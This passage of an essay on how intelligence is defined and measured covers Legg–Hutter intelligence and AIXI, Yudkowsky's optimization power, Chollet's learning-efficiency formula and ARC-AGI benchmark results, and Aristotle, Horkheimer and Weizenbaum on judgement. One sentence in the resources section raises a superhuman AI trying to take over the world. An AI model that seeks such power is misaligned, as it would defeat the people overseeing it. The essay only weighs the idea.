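- **π** is the agent, treated as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
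- **μ** is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed computer, the "reference machine".
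- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ(π)**, pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula can't weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think intelligence includes a sensible preference for simple explanations. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5, and 58 would be the wrong answer on an IQ test.

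A sensible guess can still turn out badly. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person would say yes, but the man secretly plans to shoot you if you say yes to that one. A less intelligent person who had missed the pattern might say no and live. Averaging over many environments, with more weight on the simple ones, is meant to reward sensible guesses rather than lucky ones.

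Deep Blue would score low on this measure. It would get nearly all the reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because chess takes a fairly long program to describe. In other environments it would get very little. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nine times out of ten that program picks the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random.

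They also use the example of a playground slide to show how planning raises the score. Resting at the bottom on turn k earns a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but climbing and then sliding down on the next turn earns more than five times as much as resting for both turns. A program that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, while one that considers the next two will climb.

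Human scores are harder to estimate. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They wonder whether some machine-learning programs might score about as well as a person. If a modest program did outrank people, that would count heavily against the measure under Carnap's requirement of similarity. But nobody can calculate the scores, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something.

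One could approximate the score by testing an agent in a large sample of environments. José Hernández-Orallo had already built a similar test for prediction alone, the C-Test, with questions such as how to continue the letters a, d, g, j. The complexity of each question can be calculated, and people have taken the test with sensible results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test is passive, whereas success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator".

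### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score is AIXI, which Hutter had designed some years earlier. It joins Solomonoff's ideal predictor to an ideal planner. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)) and adjusts that weight according to how well the environment predicted what has happened so far. It works through every possible sequence of future actions and responses, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

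AIXI's first place is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI. No computer could run AIXI, since it would need the complexity of every environment, and even with those values it would have far too many futures to evaluate.

AIXI still helps clarify the definition because it shows that prediction and planning are enough to get the highest score. It has no separate faculty for creativity, understanding or good judgement. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires one of these must either show that AIXI would have it anyway or reject the measure.

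### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the computer used to measure it, much as a program's length depends on the programming language. An environment that rewards alternating between two actions takes fewer bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for alternation than in one without. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so the complexities differ by at most a constant number of bits, but even a one-bit difference can change which agent is rated more intelligent.

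Suppose there were only three environments and two agents, with these scores and complexities:

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Complexity on machine 1 | Weight on machine 1 | Complexity on machine 2 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.0625 |

On machine 1, A's intelligence is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.525. B's is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.5375, so B is slightly more intelligent. On machine 2, the second and third environments each take one more bit to describe. A now scores 0.4875 and B scores 0.369, so A is clearly more intelligent, even though both agents do exactly as well in every environment as they did before.

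Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted.

They start with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They then construct an environment that seems normal as long as the agent follows the rule, but never rewards it again once it breaks the rule. They call this permanent lack of reward "hell". On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it gets almost all the weight. An AIXI built on that machine will follow the rule whenever it expects even a small reward from doing so, because it assigns a high probability to losing all future reward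 if it breaks the rule. It will never discover otherwise, because it would have to break the rule to find out.

This can make AIXI stupid by an ordinary standard. In a game that rewards each correct prediction of a binary digit, an AIXI might get stuck with a rule that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. Leike and Hutter prove that for any version of the measure, some AIXI built on a different machine scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score.

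One can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure, by choosing a universal machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on one environment. In that environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as you like. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a "relative theory". Their conclusion is notable because Hutter invented AIXI and helped devise the measure.

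This problem affects prediction less. If Solomonoff's predictor has to continue a sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the machine can add only a limited number of mistakes. The predictor keeps receiving the sequence whatever it predicts, so the data eventually correct a bad starting assumption. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so although AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, it may never find out what would have happened if it had behaved differently. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky and Soares's point that good prediction takes planning.

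The obvious defence of the measure is that Leike and Hutter's machines are perverse. They agree that the machines are unnatural and hope the examples will help people find a natural one, but nobody has so far. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily computers can imitate one another, and proved that his method gives no answer. One could instead require that the machine and some standard computer can easily imitate each other, but someone would still have to choose the standard computer.

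Leike and Hutter prove that when all computable environments are included, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a given rival. So if two agents ever score differently, their ranking depends on the weights, and each comes out ahead under some choice of them.

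The measure is therefore exact only once someone has chosen a machine. A scoring rule for forecasts has a similar gap, since it doesn't determine which questions to ask. Legg and Hutter tried to fill the gap by including every computable question, but they still had to decide how to weight the questions. Any sensible choice will probably rank a chess program and a versatile learner in the same order. But when two agents have very different strengths, as people and AI systems do, the choice may determine which one scores higher.

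### Does the definition merely describe what computers do?

Some sceptics think that defining intelligence as prediction and planning unfairly favours machines. They argue that if "intelligence" means the sort of thing computers do, then computers are trivially intelligent, and predicting that they will become more so isn't very interesting.

The complaint is wrong about where the definition came from. Legg and Hutter took theirs from definitions of human intelligence, and people were forecasting the weather and planning harvests long before there were computers. The definition also excludes most of what computers do. A payroll program, for example, neither predicts nor plans. And we have to test a particular machine to find out whether it can plan a drug trial or predict how a negotiation will go, which would be unnecessary if the definition were trivial.

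A better version of the complaint is that the framework of actions and rewards comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Legg and Hutter report that the most common criticism of their work was that it was obviously wrong, and the second most common was that it was obviously correct and everyone already knew it. They reply to the second that nobody had put these ideas together before, and that they had also argued that the result deserves to be called intelligence.

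Still, the framework fits some activities better than others. Deciding what should earn a reward is easy in chess but harder in writing a history of the Reformation. A tester who leaves out activities because they are hard to score would favour systems that are good at the rest. This would be a fault in the choice of tests, since writing a good history also achieves a goal.

### Do the formal results support it?

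Yudkowsky and Soares say that "various formal results" support their division of intelligence into prediction and steering. They explain two: the logarithmic scoring rule, which we can use to grade probabilities, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which we can use to describe an agent whose preferences are consistent. Legg and Hutter's work adds that AIXI is the best possible agent if we measure agents by their weighted reward. None of these results could show that intelligence consists in prediction and planning, because each starts from a prior choice of what to study.

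A defender could reply that this standard is too strict. Temperature is an exact concept that appears in many useful laws, though no theorem proves that it is the right concept for physics. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to see their definition of intelligence the same way. They don't object to people defining the word differently elsewhere, and they say that "words are just words". If exactness and usefulness are enough, the scoring rule helps their case, since it gives them an exact way to grade prediction, which is half of what they call intelligence.

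The results for planning are weaker. Legg and Hutter supported their measure partly by citing proofs that AIXI performs optimally in several senses. Leike and Hutter show that one of these senses is trivial, since every agent satisfies it, and that another depends on the choice of reference machine. They say that all known optimality results for AIXI are either trivial or subjective, although AIXI may still serve as a gold standard. The mathematics makes it reasonable to study prediction and planning together, but it has not yet produced a measure of planning as good as the logarithmic score is for prediction.

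### Ability and resources

A rich fool may get more of what he wants than a poor genius. If intelligence is success at reaching goals, the fool seems to be more intelligent, which is absurd. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) makes the related point, in discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that "intelligence is not the same as power". A superhuman AI might still fail to take over the world if companies guarded their systems better and laboratories were harder to misuse. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* adds that people become powerful mostly by having the authority and trust to get others to work with them, and less by brilliant scheming.

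The Legg–Hutter measure controls for differences in money and authority quite well. All agents face the same environments and can send the same signals, so a test can give a more intelligent agent and a less intelligent one the same bank balance and compare what they do with it. Chen's plan to test everyone in a simulation with the same physical abilities works the same way. But actual records of success don't come from such tests. When a company's AI makes a fortune on the stock market, we have to ask how much of its success is due to the company's capital and fast connection to the exchange.

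It is harder to decide whether a definition of intelligence should account for resources inside the agent, such as computing power. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table that someone else has filled in. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine highly intelligent if it really succeeded in a huge range of environments, however absurd its methods. They think adding a limit on resources to the definition is either superfluous, because reality already imposes one, or wrong. They say a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

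Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), where he proposed dividing an agent's "optimization power" by the resources it uses. He measured optimization power by how rare it is for an outcome to be at least as good, by the agent's own standards, as the one it achieved. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is that good, the agent has done 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Since the measure uses each agent's own preferences, it can in principle compare agents with different goals. In *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Muehlhauser adopted "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition, though he admitted it was imprecise.

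This view is attractive partly because it explains why natural selection seems stupid even though it produced eyes and wings. Natural selection neither predicts nor plans. Yudkowsky thinks human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have done overwhelmingly better.

But a rare outcome is not always hard to produce. A reader named Toby asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks. In the first, a program has to output 10 million bits with no two neighbours the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the 10 million bits have to form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more sequences qualify, so success counts for less, yet this task is very hard, while a beginner could program the first in a few lines. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see the pattern, and that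 it would be the harder one for anyone guessing at random. That is true, but we would want a measure of intelligence to reward seeing the pattern.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to dividing output by resources. He thought one should instead study how an agent's output changes as each of its inputs changes, as economists do with factories. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, division gives them the same intelligence. Yudkowsky agreed that they might not be equally intelligent, and that the second was probably better designed. There is also no obvious exchange rate between different resources, such as memory and processing time. Market prices would provide one, but a measure that relied on them couldn't be used to assess the intelligence of the market itself.

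Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This claim is much safer and avoids rating the rich fool a genius, but it leaves many pairs of minds unranked, such as a person and an AI that plans better while using thousands of times as much electricity. The Legg–Hutter measure, by contrast, ignores the electricity and counts only success.

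## The view that intelligence is learning new skills efficiently

Yudkowsky divided what an agent achieves by the resources it uses, but he had no good way to add up different resources. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, also divides by resources, but he counts only information. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that the less knowledge and practice a system needs to learn new skills, the more intelligent it is.

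### Buying skill

When a person plays chess well, we can reasonably infer that they are intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so they must have learned it, and whatever allowed them to learn it would have allowed them to learn many other things. We can't make the same inference about Deep Blue, because its programmers supplied its knowledge of chess. Chollet thinks the intelligence was the programmers', and says that a program of this kind is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone writes a proof.

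Training data can also give a program skill. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. When it meets a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play better than any human, but it would play badly if the designers changed the rules, and more examples of the old game wouldn't help. Computing power can give a program skill too. Chollet leaves it out of his formula, though he says one could add it.

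If he is right, we can't judge how intelligent a system is from its skill at a fixed task. This applies to forecasting as well as chess, since a program that forecasts inflation very accurately may do so because of sixty years of data and a team of economists.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet's score for a system on one task is, roughly:

skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

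He then multiplies by the value of the task and averages over many tasks. The parts are as follows:

- **Scope** is the set of tasks in the average. Chollet says that the choice of tasks and their values is subjective, and recommends tasks that matter to humans.
- **Prior knowledge** is the share of the task's solution that the system has before it starts practising. If the shortest program that solves the task is 1,000 bits long, and someone who could consult the untrained system would need only another 800 bits, its prior knowledge is 0.2.
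- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives in practice, measured on the same scale. Repeating a lesson adds nothing for a learner who has already absorbed it, but it adds to the total of one who hasn't.
- **Difficulty of generalising** is the share of the solution that one still couldn't get from the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. If that program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

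Suppose programs A and B learn a card game to the same standard. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.2, and the difficulty of generalising is 0.4 for both. A needs experience of 0.3, while B needs 1.8 because it has to repeat many lessons. If we set the skill and the value of the task to 1, A scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8 and B scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2. They play equally well, but by this measure A is four times as intelligent on this task. If a programmer typed a winning strategy into a third program, C, then C has nothing to generalise, so it scores zero however well it plays.

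Like the Legg–Hutter measure, the formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it for real systems, and its results depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet intends his definition as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only true one. Carnap thought we should judge such proposals by their usefulness.

He does reject Legg and Hutter's attempt to cover every computable environment. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible rules.

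Chen raises two further problems for defining intelligence as efficient learning. Computers can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, so the definition seems to make them far more intelligent than people. Chollet's definition avoids this problem because it measures how much information a learner needs, not how long learning takes. In Chen's other example, which is harder to answer, one student learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, while another starts slowly but is faster at the end. Chollet's formula can rank them only after someone has chosen the level of skill they must reach, and choosing a different level may reverse the ranking.

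*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. That would be enough to make efficient learning worth testing.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Since Chollet couldn't calculate his formula, he designed a test meant to give everyone the same prior knowledge and experience. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that every shape falls to the bottom. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

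Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. To limit the role of prior knowledge, the puzzles require only ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. Each puzzle is different, so memorised answers don't help. If these measures work, a higher score should indicate more efficient learning.

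In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, which is one way to gain skill through computation. Scores rose sharply once companies built models that reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, introduced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, and people take about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 90.4% by July 2026. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its new model in its table for *GPT-6 Astra*.

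The foundation suspects that part of this improvement came from companies training models on puzzles like those in the test, intentionally or not. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few puzzles in the real test will be very new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports some evidence of such training. The foundation's testers gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers.

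If a model has already practised on millions of similar puzzles, that practice counts as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula. The test can't measure this knowledge, so a score of 95% shows great skill at ARC puzzles but not how much information the model needed to acquire that skill.

### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small computer games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, build a model that predicts what each action will do, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. The older puzzles provided all the evidence at the start, but here the player has to gather it by trying things, so exploration and planning are part of the test.

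Players score more if they use fewer actions. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the formula divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result, with no bonus for beating the human. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1% for that level.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | Score |
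|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper; the best score in the first reports was 0.37%. People can solve all the games, but a typical person doesn't necessarily score 100%. At launch, the human standard was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

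Astra has two scores because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it determines how much of its earlier actions and reasoning the model can see. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and deleted its oldest moves once the record became too long. Sol therefore had to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

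ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used in September. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning and summarises long conversations. Better memory helped Astra more than extra thinking did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

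The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same treatment. For comparing a model with people, the adapter seems fairer, since human players can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, but not software written for the benchmark. He has good reason to exclude such software. The designers of one hand-made harness had done the learning for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 97.1% with it on a game they knew and 0% on one they didn't.

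With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, so by the test's measure it learned the games more efficiently than most people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than humans even in games they could finish. It found that the best models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

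There are two more reasons for caution. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a system can take fewer actions by computing more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) observes that the scoring strongly favours detailed analysis of the grid and advance planning over trial and error. A company may also have trained its model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained on similar games, and Astra might do better on Witness. But Astra also came out after the format was public, and the number of actions it took doesn't measure how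 much relevant practice it had beforehand.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also makes learning central, but argues that researchers should stop aiming for general intelligence. LeCun, one of the co-authors, had earlier endorsed the claim that the essence of intelligence is prediction.

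Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence seems general only because people don't notice what they can't do. They consider Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

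Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and say that protein folding and laundry folding should be handled by different AIs.

They acknowledge that their proposal is close to Chollet's. They criticise him for calling human intelligence "general" when he admits that it is general only in a limited sense, but this objection is about terminology and doesn't affect his formula. Their more substantial objection is to his wish to use human performance as the benchmark, which they think would lead researchers to neglect valuable things that no human can do.

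Goldfeder and colleagues reject the Legg–Hutter definition because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But a measure can rank agents even if none of them comes near the top, so this objection would matter only if Legg and Hutter were setting a target. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. That average counts all problems equally, whereas Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones.

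Goldfeder and colleagues also don't say whether they measure learning speed by time or by number of examples. Suppose a machine learns to recognise a bird from a million photographs in an hour, and a child learns from five photographs over a week. The machine takes less time, but the child needs far fewer examples, and Chollet's formula would favour the child if they started with similar knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues don't explain what makes a task useful either, though their definition depends on it. Their argument for specialisation concerns how well a system performs after training, so one general learner may still be able to train both a system that folds proteins and one that folds laundry.

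### Is efficient learning just good prediction?

Someone who thinks intelligence is prediction can reply that Chollet has described the same ability in other words. Learning a rule from three examples means being able to predict the fourth correctly, and a more efficient learner needs less data to make accurate predictions.

The logarithmic score already rewards fast learning if we count from the first question. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about an unfamiliar game. Both start by giving the right answer a probability of 0.5 and later give it 0.9, but one improves after 2 questions and the other after 50. They end with the same skill, but over the 100 questions the fast learner loses about 17 bits and the slow one about 58. The Legg–Hutter measure also favors fast learners, because an agent that learns slowly misses reward in the meantime.

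There is also some experimental support. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) mentions CompressARC, a program that works on one puzzle at a time and tries to solve it by finding a short description of it. It solved roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1, so compression alone allows some learning from a few examples, but only a limited amount. When Astra succeeded at ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that it had written itself compact rules for how each game worked and used them to plan. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to simulate a game and checked their predictions against what happened. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend building systems with world models, because a system that can simulate the results of its actions can plan in unfamiliar situations.

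Chollet denies that generalising is the same as compressing past behaviour. In his example, a program learns that the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both points is to label everything above zero "true" and everything else "false". But this rule gets the next point, −0.1, wrong, because its label is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one would have got it right.

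This is a good objection to keeping only the shortest rule, but it doesn't refute the view that intelligence is prediction. If −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. Solomonoff's ideal predictor also keeps every program that fits the data so far, so it still has the others when the short rule fails.

The two views differ in how they treat what a system already knew. A doctor with forty years' experience can predict which treatments will work far better than a brilliant first-year student can, but Chollet would still count the student as more intelligent if she learns more from each case. People often distinguish being clever from being well informed, so his definition captures something that a forecasting score on familiar cases misses. But if a new disease appears, the student should soon start to catch up, and a forecasting test made up of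 such cases would show her advantage. A test of prediction and planning on sufficiently new problems will therefore measure much of what Chollet cares about.

Chollet would still disagree with Legg and Hutter about a machine whose builders had prepared it for everything. It might predict and plan better than any human on every problem it met, yet Chollet's formula would give it a score close to zero because it never had to learn. That score seems odd, though perhaps no odder than calling Block's enormous lookup table highly intelligent, as Legg and Hutter would.

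## The view that intelligence includes judging what is worth doing

A tradition older than the work of Chollet or of Legg and Hutter holds that intelligence includes judging which ends are worth reaching, as well as skill at reaching given ends. Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about a machine whose builders had prepared it for everything, but none of them would mark a machine down for having a silly goal. In their tests, somebody else decides what counts as success. Even in the games of ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out the goal for themselves, the designers set the goal.

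### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to do what leads to "the mark we have set before ourselves, and to hit it". This is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence. Aristotle admires cleverness only when the mark is noble, and otherwise calls it "mere smartness".

Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires a true view of what makes a human life good as a whole. A clever but bad man may correctly work out how to get what he wants and succeed, but on Aristotle's view he will have got himself "a great evil". For example, a treasurer who embezzles for years without leaving a trace has planned very well but lacks practical wisdom.

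Aristotle also argues that practical wisdom isn't a skill. In a craft, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it by accident. A pianist who plays wrong notes as a joke is still a good pianist. With practical wisdom, the deliberate mistake is worse, because a wise person doesn't knowingly aim at something bad. So no test of how well people achieve their chosen goals could measure practical wisdom.

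Some of what Aristotle includes under practical wisdom is just good prediction, though. He says that knowing light meat is wholesome won't help someone who doesn't know that chicken is light, and that young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because they lack experience of particular cases. He reports that people credit even some animals with practical wisdom, because they show foresight about their own lives. They deny it to Thales, who knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was good for him. (Thales comes off better in the story about the olive presses.)

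Aristotle is less clear about whether reasoning supplies the ends. In one passage, he says that good character makes us aim at the right thing and practical wisdom finds the means. In another, he says that practical wisdom includes a true grasp of the end. On either reading, nobody can have practical wisdom without being good, because wickedness makes people mistaken about what to aim at. Someone who wants "intelligence" to name a purely intellectual ability could therefore accept everything Aristotle says and use the word for cleverness.

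We can test part of Aristotle's view. He says that pleasure and pain corrupt our judgement about what to do, but not about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. He should therefore expect corrupt people to do as well as decent ones at geometry, and presumably at forecasting the weather, but worse at judging what to aim for. It is easy to check how well they do at geometry and forecasting, but checking their judgement about aims requires a standard for the right answers. The best one may be whether people later wish they had aimed at something else. By that standard, a corrupt person who dies rich and contented would be evidence against Aristotle. His defenders could reply that such a person is still deceived, but they would need to say what evidence would show otherwise.

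### Horkheimer and Weizenbaum

Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher who helped found the Frankfurt School of social theory, thought that the modern world had lost sight of this distinction. *Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer, 1947) defines "subjective reason" as the ability to work out how probable things are and so find the right means to a given end. Bostrom's definition, 65 years later, is almost the same, but Horkheimer used his to describe what had gone wrong. Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists had believed in an "objective reason" with which people also judged ends, by how well a person's life fitted the order of the world. They thought calculating means was only a limited part of it.

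Horkheimer argues that if reason only finds means, we can compare two aims only by asking which better serves a third. The claim that freedom is better than oppression then has no more support from reason than the claim that red is more beautiful than blue. If a powerful group would gain from a dictatorship and had a real chance of setting one up, the only reasoned objection would be that the plan might backfire.

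These consequences are unwelcome, but that doesn't show that reason can judge ends. One can think that it does without believing in a rational order of the world. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* (1995) describes objective reason more modestly, as reflecting on one's goals and trying to determine which preferences one ought to have. People certainly attempt this. The question is whether the reasoning itself can change what they ultimately want, without new facts or an appeal to something else they already wanted.

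Suppose a man reads an argument that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, learns nothing new about farming, and gives up meat. Reasoning seems to have changed one of his goals. A sceptic will say that the man already cared about suffering, and the argument only showed him what followed from that. It is hard to tell who is right about any one person. But if the sceptic assumes a hidden desire whatever the evidence, his theory can't be tested.

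Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied Horkheimer's worry to computers. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning people's statements back into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13. *Judging Computation* quotes him as saying that the behaviour of German academics under Hitler weighed on him heavily, and that he couldn't sit by and watch MIT behave in the same way. It also lists Horkheimer's "instrumental reason" among the ideas Weizenbaum took up in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976).

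The book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing comes from judgement, which can take in things like emotions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum as saying that computers can make judicial decisions in the sense that they can "flip coins in much more sophisticated ways" than people can. He allows that their decisions may sometimes be correct, but says they will rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

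One claim is that we ought not to let computers decide court cases. This might be right however intelligent computers become, because a defendant may be entitled to a judge who can answer for the sentence. Berry quotes Weizenbaum's earlier complaint that no human is responsible any longer for the machine's output, which leaves nobody to argue with. But good moral reasons not to use a machine don't make it less intelligent.

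The other claim is that calculation, however good, is not judgement. Weizenbaum concedes that a computer may reach the right verdict, so we have to test the basis for its verdicts, which we could do by changing one fact at a time. A good judge will reconsider a sentence if she learns that the thief stole to feed a child, but not if she learns the thief's postcode. She can also give proper weight to a circumstance that has never come up before. A program that had only picked up statistical patterns in past sentencing would probably fail such a test. If a program did as well as the best judges, it would be wrong to compare its decisions to coin tosses. Weizenbaum could still say that it had no compassion, but he would then be objecting to what it feels rather than to what it can work out.

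Weizenbaum may not have thought of judgement as part of intelligence. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes*, he writes that however much intelligence computers attain, it will always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns". He allows that computers could have any amount of intelligence, but says they would still lack something more important.

### Reckoning and judgment

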